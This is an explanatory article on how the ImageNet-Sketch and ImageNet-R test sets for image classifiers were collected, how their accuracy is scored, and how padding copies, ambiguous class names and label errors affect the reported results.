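# How ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were collected and are scored, and what this does to reported accuracy

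## ImageNet's 1,000 classes and how a classifier is scored

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are two public collections of labelled images for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Most classifiers learn from photographs, but these collections hold renditions, which are depictions of an object other than a plain photograph, such as a drawing, painting, toy or sculpture. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering 1,000 classes of object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of many kinds but covers only 200 of those classes.

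Papers mostly report a model's performance on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch as a single number, its accuracy. To understand what that number measures and whether it can be compared between papers, a reader needs to know which images were kept, which answers were allowed and what the result was compared with. Both sets take their classes from ImageNet, an older collection of photographs, so the explanation starts there.

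### The classes

Work on ImageNet, the older collection, began in 2007. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images, which its makers sorted by the categories of WordNet, an English lexical database. WordNet groups synonyms into sets ("synsets") and links the sets in a hierarchy, so that a German shepherd is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. Every synset has a WordNet ID, a letter for the part of speech followed by eight digits. The ID for banana, for example, is n07753592, where n stands for noun (*Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata*, 2018). ImageNet uses these IDs to name its classes and image folders. They are clumsy but less ambiguous than English names. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that two classes share the name "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

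From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the 21,841 synsets, and the 2012 edition, known as ImageNet-1k, is still the standard benchmark. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give its size as 1,281,167 training photographs (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class) and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers never published the test labels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note that most papers therefore report accuracy on the validation photographs. Unqualified, "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on those photographs.

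The organisers chose the 1,000 classes partly at random and partly to suit the contest, not as a balanced sample of the visible world. In the first year they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, dropping categories such as "New Zealand beach", because contestants now also had to draw a box around the object, which is hard to do for a beach. In 2012 they added 90 dog breeds in place of other classes to test classifiers on fine distinctions, so ImageNet-1k has 120 breeds of dog. It has three classes of person, by the count in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021): groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

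The organisers required that no class be an ancestor of another in WordNet, so there are classes for dog breeds but no class "dog". "Lighthouse" is a single class, with no other kinds of lighthouse to confuse it with. A classifier that has learned roughly what a lighthouse looks like will get most lighthouses right, but a rough idea of a Norfolk terrier won't help it tell one from a Norwich terrier. Dogs make up 6,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so a test set that leaves out most of the breeds will tend to be easier, whatever its images look like.

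Some classes overlap despite the rule. ImageNet-1k has both "laptop" and "notebook computer", and both "sunglasses" and "sunglass" (WordNet defines the latter as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures show sunglasses). Kisel and colleagues identified 151 such troublesome classes and ran OpenCLIP, an open-source classifier, on the validation photographs. Its accuracy was 73.5% on the troublesome classes and 86.6% on the rest. This 13-point gap somewhat overstates how much these problems lower accuracy, because Kisel and colleagues began their search with classes on which another classifier did badly.

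### Photographs only

The ImageNet team found candidate images for each class by querying image search engines with the synset's synonyms, in English and in translation. Only about one result in ten showed the right object. *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (Deng, 2012), a doctoral thesis by one of ImageNet's builders, describes how paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the candidates beside a definition of the synset and clicked on those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes for a hard class like "Burmese cat" than for "cat".

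The workers judged one class at a time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that they were asked whether an image contained a given object, not which of the 1,000 labels fit it best. An image accepted as "desk" can also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are classes too. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation photographs show objects from more than one class, yet each photograph has only one label. Label accuracy also varies between classes. Deng had a separate group of people check 80 synsets, drawn at random from different levels of the mammal and vehicle branches, and they found 99.7% of the images correct on average. When Kisel and colleagues had an expert check four weasel-like classes, 68% of the "mink" labels were right, as were 2% of the "black-footed ferret" labels. They chose those classes because the labels looked bad,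 so Deng's average may well hold for other classes, but it doesn't hold for these two.

The workers were also told to choose "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.," as Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction, and the two rendition test sets exist because of this rule. Recht and colleagues, who later repeated the collection procedure as closely as they could, also told their workers to avoid drawings and paintings. The ImageNet workers were clicking quickly through grids of pictures, and they did not always follow the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a few classes already contain many renditions, including "triceratops", an extinct animal that cannot be photographed alive.

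Even so, a classifier that learned from ImageNet-1k has had little but photographs to learn from. Testing it on sketches or plush toys is a test under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images that went into training and those in the test. Recht and colleagues give a way to separate such a shift from other reasons for a drop in accuracy. Let S be the original test images, drawn from a distribution D of possible images and labels, and let S′ be new test images drawn from another distribution D′. For any classifier, the difference in error splits up as follows:

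error(S) − error(S′) = [error(S) − error(D)] + [error(D) − error(D′)] + [error(D′) − error(S′)]

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, reflects years of tuning models on the same test images. The middle bracket, the distribution gap, is the part due to the shift. The last bracket comes from chance in which images were sampled, and it is small. With 10,000 images, chance moves an accuracy by at most about one point either way at 95% confidence, and by the same calculation, around half a point for sets the size of ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. A difference of five or ten points on those sets therefore has some systematic cause.

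When accuracy drops on a new test set, the cause need not be the one in the set's name. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for the ImageNet classes, from the same photo-sharing site as the validation set and with nearly the same instructions, and accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points across dozens of models. ResNet-152, a widely used network, went from 78.3% to 67.0%. When they kept only the images that workers had found easiest to agree on, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original levels. If small differences in how photographs are picked can lower accuracy by 11 points, then a drop on sketches combines the effect of sketching with the effect of how the sketches were picked. The ranking of the models barely changed between the old and new photographs, which is some reason to trust rankings more than accuracy levels, though this comparison involved only photographs.

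Whether renditions are a shift also depends on the model's training data. One model in the ImageNet-R experiments was trained on about a billion Instagram images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram contains renditions, so the model may have already seen images like a cartoon lighthouse during training.

### From an image to a score

The usual reference model is ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of a network that He, Zhang and colleagues trained at several depths on ImageNet-1k in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). These networks have shortcut connections, which carry a signal past some layers unchanged and make networks this deep easier to train.

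ResNet-50 takes in a square crop of the image, 224 pixels on a side. Its last layer outputs 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one per class in a fixed order. Logits can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, because softmax doesn't change the order. There is no option for "none of these", so the network outputs one of its 1,000 classes even when the picture shows something outside its list.

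Take an imaginary classifier with five classes and a drawing of a Norfolk terrier.

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwich terrier | 2.5 | 12.18 | 53.9% |
| Norfolk terrier | 2.0 | 7.39 | 32.7% |
| Strawberry | 0.5 | 1.65 | 7.3% |
| Goldfish | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.4% |
| Lighthouse | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.6% |

The answer is "Norwich terrier", which is wrong. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one, so mistaking one terrier for another counts the same as mistaking a terrier for a lighthouse. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the labelled class is anywhere among the five highest. Suppose the imaginary classifier goes through five images, and the labelled class comes second on the terrier and then first, first, fourth and first on the others. Its top-1 accuracy is three out of five, or 60%.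 A top-2 rule would give 80%. Its top-5 accuracy is 100%, as it would be for any classifier, because there are only five classes. A score therefore depends partly on how many classes there are to choose from, and if "Norwich terrier" were not among them, the same logits would have given the right answer for the terrier.

With 1,000 classes, top-5 accuracy is a meaningful test, and it was the contest's main measure. Russakovsky and colleagues justify it with a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" should not be penalized. They also tried top-1 error and a measure that penalized confusion between related classes less, found that all three ranked the contestants in the same order, and kept top-5. Work on the rendition sets mainly uses top-1. Some papers report error, which is 100% minus accuracy.

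Reported accuracy also depends on the test procedure, even when the images and labels are fixed. On the validation photographs, He and colleagues report a top-1 error of 22.85% for the 50-layer network when they average its outputs over ten crops of each image, and 20.74% when they use a more elaborate procedure that averages over several image sizes. The two results differ by about two percentage points, although the network's design is the same.

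*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. The two were trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image and its own text receive similar numerical codes. To classify a picture, the user supplies the written names of the classes and picks the name whose code is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification. Using it, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

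Top-1 accuracy applies to both kinds of model, with CLIP's similarity scores used in place of logits, so their results can appear in the same table. Wang and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch for AlexNet, an older network. Hendrycks and colleagues report a top-1 error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R for ResNet-50, which is an accuracy of 36.1%. These two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the models, the images and the number of possible answers all differ. AlexNet is about 20 points behind ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, and it had 1,000 possible answers where ResNet-50 had 200. The threefold difference therefore doesn't show that sketches are three times as hard as renditions in general, or that ResNet-50 is three times as good as AlexNet at recognising them.

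## 2019: ImageNet-Sketch collects sketches of all 1,000 classes

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test their own training method. They suspected that image classifiers rely on small local patterns, such as fur or a patch of colour, and neglect the shape of the whole object. A pencil drawing has no colour and little natural texture, so a classifier that depends on those should do badly on it. The largest existing sketch collection they mention, *Quick, Draw!*, has 345 classes, and PACS, which researchers often used for this kind of test, has only seven. Wang and colleagues wanted a set that matched ImageNet's validation photographs in classes and size, so that anyone with an ImageNet classifier could test it on the sketches without retraining.

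### From a search query to 50 images

For each class, the researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, with the colour filter set to black and white, and fetched 100 images. They manually deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes. If fewer than 50 images remained for a class, they added flipped and rotated copies.

They do not say how many classes they padded this way, how many copies they made, how far they rotated them, who did the cleaning, or whether more than one person looked at each image. The project's GitHub page, *ImageNet Sketch*, has the scripts for querying and cleaning but no count of copies either.

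Copies are probably common, because without them half of the search results had to be kept after cleaning to reach 50 images per class, compared with about one in ten for ImageNet's photographs. Search engines had improved by 2019, but some classes are very hard to sketch, such as velvet, hay, dough, lotion and consommé, which all appear in the full class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch*.

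Sources disagree on the size of the set. Wang and colleagues give it as 50,000 images, 50 per class, as do the set's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, also distributes the set. Its page describes the images as "50 for each" class but lists 50,889 in the released files, so at least some classes have more than 50.

Search engines tend to put popular, clearly captioned pictures first. For "sketch of lighthouse", those are likely to be typical drawings that show the whole tower on blank paper. This probably makes ImageNet-Sketch easier than a random sample of the world's drawings. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect, but among new photographs for the ImageNet classes, choosing the ones people most easily agreed on raised accuracy by more than ten points.

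Popular drawings also get reposted, so the top 100 results may contain the same drawing more than once even before any padding. Wang and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates. Recht and colleagues searched their new photographs for near-duplicates using several measures of image similarity, reviewed the closest pairs by eye and removed the duplicates. They also checked the original validation photographs and found very few duplicates.

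The black-and-white filter deliberately removes colour, which makes some classes harder to tell apart than they are in photographs, such as "red wine", "green snake", "little blue heron", orange and lemon. Because the filter restricts only colour, it also lets through black-and-white photographs, which later checks found among the sketches.

The copies give a class with few good drawings about the same weight as any other class. But if only ten drawings remained after cleaning, each one counts five times. Flipping a drawing left to right hardly changes the task, but rotating it can create a new and stranger test, such as a lighthouse lying on its side.

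### Ambiguous names and look-alike breeds

Most ImageNet classes have several names, and Wang and colleagues say only that they searched for the "standard" one. They label their sample images with the first name listed for each class ("racer" for "racer, race car, racing car"), so they probably searched for that name too.

The two "crane" classes, the bird and the machine, both give the query "sketch of crane". Its 100 results would yield 50 birds and 50 machines only if they split evenly and none were irrelevant. Unless Wang and colleagues changed the query for one of the classes, at least one almost certainly contains copies. "Maillot" also appears twice on Hugging Face's list, and those classes would have been harder to clean because both are swimwear.

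Other names belong to one class but have a more common meaning outside ImageNet. The class "kite" is a bird of prey, "drake" is a male duck, "boxer" is a dog, "admiral" is a butterfly and "plane" is a carpenter's tool. A search for "sketch of kite" will return many toy kites. Any that the person cleaning the results missed are mislabeled, and any that person removed left the class with fewer original drawings and more copies.

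At least one class was collected incorrectly. Hendrycks and colleagues left out "pirate ship" for this reason when they reused some of the sketches for ImageNet-R. They don't say what was wrong with it, but the full name of the class is "pirate, pirate ship", and a search for "sketch of pirate" would mostly return drawings of people. They also left out horizontally mirrored duplicates and entirely black images, but give no count of either. A single bad class makes up about 0.1% of the set, so it can change a score by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the duplicates could matter more. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues had no need to look for faults in the other 800.

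Some classes are hard to tell apart in a sketch even when the search returns the right images. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't use all 1,000 classes in ImageNet-R, partly because renditions of Norwich and Norfolk terriers are hard to distinguish. ImageNet-Sketch includes both breeds, and their labels depend on the search engine's results and on the judgment of whoever cleaned them.

Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022), in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, tried to work out which ImageNet classes can be told apart in a sketch. To train a sketch classifier on the outlines of objects in photographs, they merged classes whose objects a person would draw with the same shape. The Indian and African elephants became one class, as did the American black bear and the polar bear. The dog classes, 121 by their count, became a single "dog" class. The mergers reduced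 ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 690.

This probably overstates the problem for ImageNet-Sketch. Efthymiadis and colleagues worked with thin outlines, whereas many pencil drawings show shading and fur. Wang and colleagues' method correctly identified a sketch of an Afghan hound that the ordinary network classified as a mop. A long-haired hound is recognisable in pencil, and a dalmatian should be too. Merging the small terriers seems fair, because a sketch may not show what distinguishes one breed from another.

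### How many labels are wrong

Two papers from 2026 offer partial answers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by hand, then used the result to estimate label errors in other test sets without relabelling those. They took two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On photographs, with the corrected labels, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNet-Sketch it differed from the label 13.38% of the time. They attribute the excess to bad labels:

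(13.38% − 4.74%) × 33,120 sketches with a shared answer ≈ 2,861 wrong labels

That is 5.6% of the 50,889 sketches. The same calculation gives 456 wrong labels for ImageNet-R, or 1.5% of its 30,000 images.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but that assumes the two models behave the same way on sketches as on photographs, which is doubtful. In their own tests on validation images that show a toy, drawing or other rendition, accuracy was 2.3 points lower than usual for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 points lower for SigLIP2-g. If both models call a Norfolk terrier a Norwich terrier because the drawing doesn't show the difference, the method counts a label error where there may be none. But it also misses any errors among the 17,769 sketches on which the models disagree, so 5.6% is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum. It also doesn't show that the sketches have cleaner labels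 than the photographs, even though it is lower than the share of original validation labels that Volkov and colleagues found to be incorrect, about 12%.

The other estimate comes from a manual check of difficult sketches only. For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected images from seven test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, that a large version of CLIP got wrong in all 324 different crops. For *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had a volunteer check some of these images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 96 sketches on which the volunteer reached a decision, 34% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 24% to 44%). The volunteer had missed some known errors in a control test, and correcting for that raises the figure to 48%.

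These rates don't carry over to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole. ImageNet-Hard collects images that models get wrong, and a correct prediction is counted as wrong when the label is bad, so bad labels are more common there. Guo finds that 11% of ImageNet's photographs have a wrong label overall, against 32% of those in ImageNet-Hard. Guo's random sample suggests that ImageNet-Hard contains about 3,300 sketches. If 34% of them have wrong labels, that is about 1,100 images, or 2% of ImageNet-Sketch. This is a rough minimum, because it leaves out any errors among the other 47,000 or so sketches, and it is compatible with Volkov and colleagues' 5.6%.

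Wrong labels on this scale hardly matter for a network that gets 12% of the sketches right, but they matter more for recent models, because mislabeled images will make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

### The first results

Wang and colleagues wanted to test a method called patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR). They attach a small extra classifier to an early layer of the network, where each position responds to only a small patch of the image. The extra classifier learns to name the object from single patches, while the network learns to make that classifier fail and still classify the whole image correctly. This should force the network to combine information from across the image. They started with AlexNet already trained on ImageNet-1k and trained it with PAR for five more passes through the same photographs.

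The table shows some of their results on ImageNet-Sketch. HEX, DANN and JigGen are earlier methods for handling unfamiliar kinds of image, and PAR-M is a variant of PAR with a more powerful extra classifier.

| Method | Extra advantage | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 12.04% | 24.80% |
| HEX | none | 12.92% | 26.54% |
| PAR | none | 13.06% | 26.27% |
| DANN | unlabelled sketches in training | 13.60% | 27.12% |
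| JigGen | extra data augmentation | 14.69% | 28.98% |
| PAR | extra data augmentation | 14.94% | 29.49% |
| PAR-M | extra data augmentation | 15.01% | 29.57% |

PAR improved on AlexNet by about one point. Data augmentation, or training on altered versions of the images, added almost two more. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the augmentation included turning patches of the images grey, which is an obvious help on a black-and-white test. JigGen also had extra augmentation, and the best PAR variant beat it by only 0.32 points. PAR beat HEX on top-1 accuracy but trailed it on top-5. The results don't include AlexNet trained for five more passes without PAR, so some of the one-point gain could come from the additional training.

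The gain was much larger on PACS, where PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 54% to 62.6%. PACS has only seven classes, and the network trained on its paintings and cartoons as well as its photographs.

Wang and colleagues also compared AlexNet and PAR image by image. Both networks classified 5,025 sketches correctly, AlexNet alone another 1,098, and PAR alone another 1,617, for totals of 6,123 for AlexNet and 6,642 for PAR. These totals can be used to check how many images Wang and colleagues used.

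| Network | Correct answers | Out of 50,000 | Out of 50,889 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6,123 | 12.25% | 12.03% | 12.04% |
| PAR | 6,642 | 13.28% | 13.05% | 13.06% |

The counts match the released files, not the 50,000 images the paper describes. The remaining hundredth of a point is about four images. So the extra 889 images were very likely in the dataset from the start, and "50 per class" was a round figure.

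### How copies affect a one-point gain

Both networks answered the same images, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on the images on which only one of them was right. Let b be the number that only AlexNet got right, c the number that only PAR got right, and n the total. Then

gain = (c − b) / n = 519 / 50,889 = 1.02 points

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n = 0.10 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.02 ± 0.20 points, about two standard errors either way. If all the images are independent, the gain can't plausibly be due to chance in which images were chosen.

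Copies are not independent. Among the examples that Wang and colleagues print are eight stethoscopes that PAR got right and AlexNet called a hook. If two of them were mirror images of each other, they would be one success counted twice. In general, if drawing i appears mᵢ times and each network treats all copies of a drawing alike, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ)

When every drawing appears m times, this is √m. The real number of copies is unknown, so the table below shows hypothetical cases.

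| Assumed copies | Standard error grows by | Gain with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.02 ± 0.20 |
| Half the classes have every drawing twice | 1.22 | 1.02 ± 0.25 |
| Every drawing appears twice | 1.41 | 1.02 ± 0.28 |
| Half the classes have every drawing five times | 1.73 | 1.02 ± 0.35 |
| Every drawing appears five times | 2.24 | 1.02 ± 0.45 |

These margins are probably too large, because a network may well answer differently when a drawing is rotated. Even so, padding doesn't undo the comparison between PAR and AlexNet. For the margin to equal the gain, each drawing would have to appear about 26 times, leaving only two different drawings per class.

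The number of copies does matter for smaller differences. Wang and colleagues give no overlap counts for the other methods, so the margins here assume that any two methods disagree on about as many images as PAR and AlexNet do. PAR's 0.14-point lead over HEX is then within the margin even with no copies. With extra augmentation, PAR leads JigGen by 0.25 points, which is outside a margin of 0.20 but inside one of 0.28. Whether that lead counts as evidence depends on the number of copies, which nobody reported.

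Differences between test runs can be larger than any of these margins. Taesiri and colleagues also ran an AlexNet on ImageNet-Sketch and got 10.05%, which is two points below Wang and colleagues' figure, a gap twice as large as PAR's gain. The two groups may have used different trained copies of AlexNet or prepared the images differently. A new method's score is therefore best compared with a baseline from the same experiment. The list of results on the GitHub page doesn't allow this, since it ranks methods built on AlexNet and ResNet-50 together. Anisotropic diffusion, which is built on ResNet-50, has 24.49%, about double the AlexNet baseline. Most of that lead comes from the network, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 22.91% in Taesiri and colleagues' tests.

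In Taesiri and colleagues' run, some differences are too large for copies or a few percent of wrong labels to explain. VGG-16, another older network, scores higher than the 18-layer ResNet on photographs (71.4% to 69.5%) but lower on sketches (16.8% to 19.4%). ResNet-50 and the large CLIP model score similarly on photographs, at 75.8% and 75.0%, but CLIP gets 58.2% of the sketches right, more than two and a half times ResNet-50's share.

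## 2019 to 2021: ImageNet-R is limited to 200 classes

ImageNet-R leaves out 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including velvet, both classes named "crane" and both named "maillot". The number 200 comes from ImageNet-A, an earlier set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers misclassify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, and four of the five researchers behind it later worked on ImageNet-R.

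### The rule from ImageNet-A

Before collecting any photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 classes so that mistaking any one of them for another would be an "egregious" error. They argue that calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier tells us less about a classifier's faults than calling a Persian cat a candle. They also avoided classes that are rare ("snow leopard"), have changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), are abstract ("spiral"), usually appear as a background ("valley") or tend to overlap (such as "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid").

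They then looked for photographs that classifiers get wrong. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each candidate and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed the same confusion at most 15 times on their shortlist. They made the final selection by hand. For "dragonfly", they started with 81,413 images. A basic filter left 8,925, the shortlist had 1,452, and 80 made it into the set.

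"Natural Adversarial Examples", the 2019 paper that introduced ImageNet-A, deliberately excluded renditions from that dataset. It described testing on paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and embroidery as a separate way to measure how well a network learns shape. ImageNet-R, which consists of such renditions, followed a year later.

### Reasons for ImageNet-R's 200 classes

In the 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they also limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes, again so that mistakes would be egregious, and to reduce noise in the labels. With all 1,000 classes, the people checking the images would have had to tell apart look-alikes such as the two terriers. A few classes, such as "triceratops", were unsuitable because ImageNet already has many renditions of them.

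Each class also needed enough renditions to collect. Renditions of strawberries were easier to find than those of radiators. Unlike the other reasons, this one is practical, and it probably shaped the list of classes the most.

The two lists of 200 are quite different, with 86 classes in common when matched by WordNet ID. That is still about twice the 40 that two random lists of 200 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would share on average. Lighthouse, castle, banana and goldfinch are on both. The table shows how the mix of classes changed.

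| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Animals, including dogs | 75 (37.5%) | 112 (56%) | 398 (39.8%) |
| Dog breeds | 5 (2.5%) | 31 (15.5%) | 120 (12%) |

ImageNet-R has subjects that people like to draw, sew and sculpt, including the tiger, zebra, panda, pig, violin and pizza. It leaves out the doormat, manhole cover, parking meter, soap dispenser and washing machine, all of which are in ImageNet-A. It also leaves out the teddy bear, piggy bank and jack-o'-lantern. This fits the reason given for dropping "triceratops", since a photograph of a piggy bank already shows a rendition of a pig.

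The choice of dogs fits the stated reasons less well. ImageNet-R leaves out 89 of ImageNet's 120 breeds, which removes the worst look-alikes, but dogs still make up a larger share of its classes than of ImageNet's. It includes both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, and both the whippet and the Italian greyhound. The breeds in each pair differ mainly in size, which a drawing of one dog on blank paper doesn't show. Mixing up the two poodles is hardly more egregious than mixing up the two terriers. If all the dogs counted as one class, as in Efthymiadis and colleagues' mergers, ImageNet-R would have 170 classes.

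ImageNet-R also includes "snow leopard" alongside "leopard" and "cheetah", although the ImageNet-A team had avoided "snow leopard" because it is rare. ImageNet-R's list therefore follows the rule about egregious errors only loosely, while ImageNet-A's follows it fairly well.

The published class lists for ImageNet-A contain a mistake. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues) prints ImageNet-R's 200 classes under the heading for ImageNet-A, followed by ImageNet-A's real list. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the people who made both datasets, has the same mistake. A reader who stops at the first list will wrongly conclude that ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have identical classes.

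### From Flickr to 30,000 images

Most of the images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for a class together with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other styles included graffiti, embroidery, origami, paintings, plush objects, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the images that were renditions of the class. They used a modified version of the interface that Recht and colleagues had built for ImageNetV2, their set of new ImageNet photographs. In a second round, graduate students removed images that had the wrong label or showed objects from more than one class.

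The paper doesn't report how many images were removed in each round, how many workers looked at each image, or how many of them had to select it.

A search engine may rank its results with a neural network, and images that one network ranks highly are likely to be easy for other networks too. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues relied on labels and tags written by users when they collected ImageNet-A. The same argument applies to ImageNet-R's Flickr images, which gives them an advantage over the Google search results used for ImageNet-Sketch.

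ImageNet-R's class list also uses plainer names than ImageNet's, such as "duck" for "drake" and "scarf" for "stole". If the researchers searched with the plainer names, they avoided some of the ambiguity of queries like "sketch of drake". But they may also have widened the classes, since most cartoon ducks are not recognisably male and most scarves are not stoles.

Finally, the researchers added the drawings that Wang and colleagues had collected for the same classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, as *Robust Visual Representation Learning with Multi-modal Prior Knowledge for Image Classification* (2024) also notes. Because they left out the faulty "pirate ship" drawings, 199 classes remained:

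199 classes × 50 drawings = 9,950

So at most about 10,000 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images come from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give the exact number, but it is lower because they also left out some other faulty drawings. They don't list rotated copies among their exclusions, and Wang and colleagues had also used those as padding, so ImageNet-R may include some.

### Images per class and per style

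ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 classes, an average of 150 per class. Hendrycks and colleagues list the classes but not the number of images in each. They don't describe any attempt to make the classes equal in size, so popular subjects probably have more than 150 images and others fewer. Ordinary top-1 accuracy counts every image equally, so a class with 300 images affects the score three times as much as a class with 100.

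The images also carry style tags. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of tasks for training models that answer questions about pictures, uses 15 of them: art, cartoon, deviantart, embroidery, graffiti, graphic, misc, origami, painting, sculpture, sketch, sticker, tattoo, toy and videogame. These categories overlap. DeviantArt is a website where artists post their work, so a cartoon from that site could reasonably have any of three tags. (*Robust Visual Representation Learning* takes the tag for a style and writes of "deviant styles".)

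*Pic2Word* (2023) introduces a method for searching for images using a picture and a few words. It treats ImageNet-R's style tags as noisy and uses only four of them: cartoon, origami, toy and sculpture. Its searches cover 16,983 images, including both those four styles and ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the photographs are the 10,000 validation images of the 200 classes, the four styles have 6,983 images, or 23% of ImageNet-R.

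Drawings from ImageNet-Sketch could make up as much as 33% of ImageNet-R. Black-and-white sketches may well be the largest single style in the dataset, which people usually describe as a mixture of many styles. Average accuracy over the whole set can hide large differences between styles, and noise in the style tags makes those differences harder to measure.

### A filter that was never applied

The ImageNet-R page in TensorFlow's library of data sets has a serious error. It states that the researchers kept only images that ResNet-50 models fail to classify correctly, which describes ImageNet-A. The mistaken phrase follows a full stop but starts with a lowercase letter, so someone probably pasted it from a description of ImageNet-A. Hugging Face's ImageNet-R page has nearly the same summary without it.

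The scores also show that ImageNet-R is not made up only of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, but only 2.2% of ImageNet-A. Small differences between trained copies of the network could not produce a score of 36% on a set of its own failures.

*DualPrompt* (2022) makes a similar mistake. It describes ImageNet-R as a mixture of newly collected styles and ImageNet examples that standard models such as ResNet get wrong. The paper is about continual learning, in which a model learns classes in batches and should not forget the earlier ones. It also introduced a version of the set for continual learning, Split ImageNet-R, so many people have probably read its description without ever looking at the original.

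Nobody used a classifier's answers to decide which Flickr images to keep in ImageNet-R, so a lead over ResNet-50 on this set is evidence of better recognition. If the images had been chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, the selection itself would lower its score and the score of any network that makes similar mistakes. A new model could then beat ResNet-50 by a wide margin just by making different mistakes.

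### Cleaner labels

The best argument for limiting ImageNet-R to 200 classes is that the labels are more accurate. Volkov and colleagues estimate that 1.5% of ImageNet-R's labels are wrong, compared with 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch's.

Part of the improvement must come from the two rounds of checking, and it is hard to say how much comes from the choice of classes. If the two datasets share 10,000 drawings, and these had ImageNet-Sketch's average error rate, they would contain about 560 wrong labels, but Volkov and colleagues estimate only 456 in all of ImageNet-R. Either these 200 classes had better drawings than the other 800, or the researchers removed many of the bad ones, or the datasets share far fewer than 10,000 drawings. All of these numbers are rough, so the comparison is only suggestive.

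ImageNet-A provides more direct evidence about class choice. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts classifiers' mistakes by cause, including overlap between classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". On ImageNet-A, it finds no overlap mistakes for human-made objects and fewer than 22 for animals and other living things. Choosing classes carefully can therefore nearly eliminate these unfair errors.

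I expect the benefit to be smaller on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A's five dog breeds are the Chihuahua, golden retriever, Rottweiler, German shepherd and pug, which people are unlikely to confuse. ImageNet-R has 31 breeds, including two kinds of poodle, and many of its pictures show less detail than a photograph.

### Easy subjects, clearly shown

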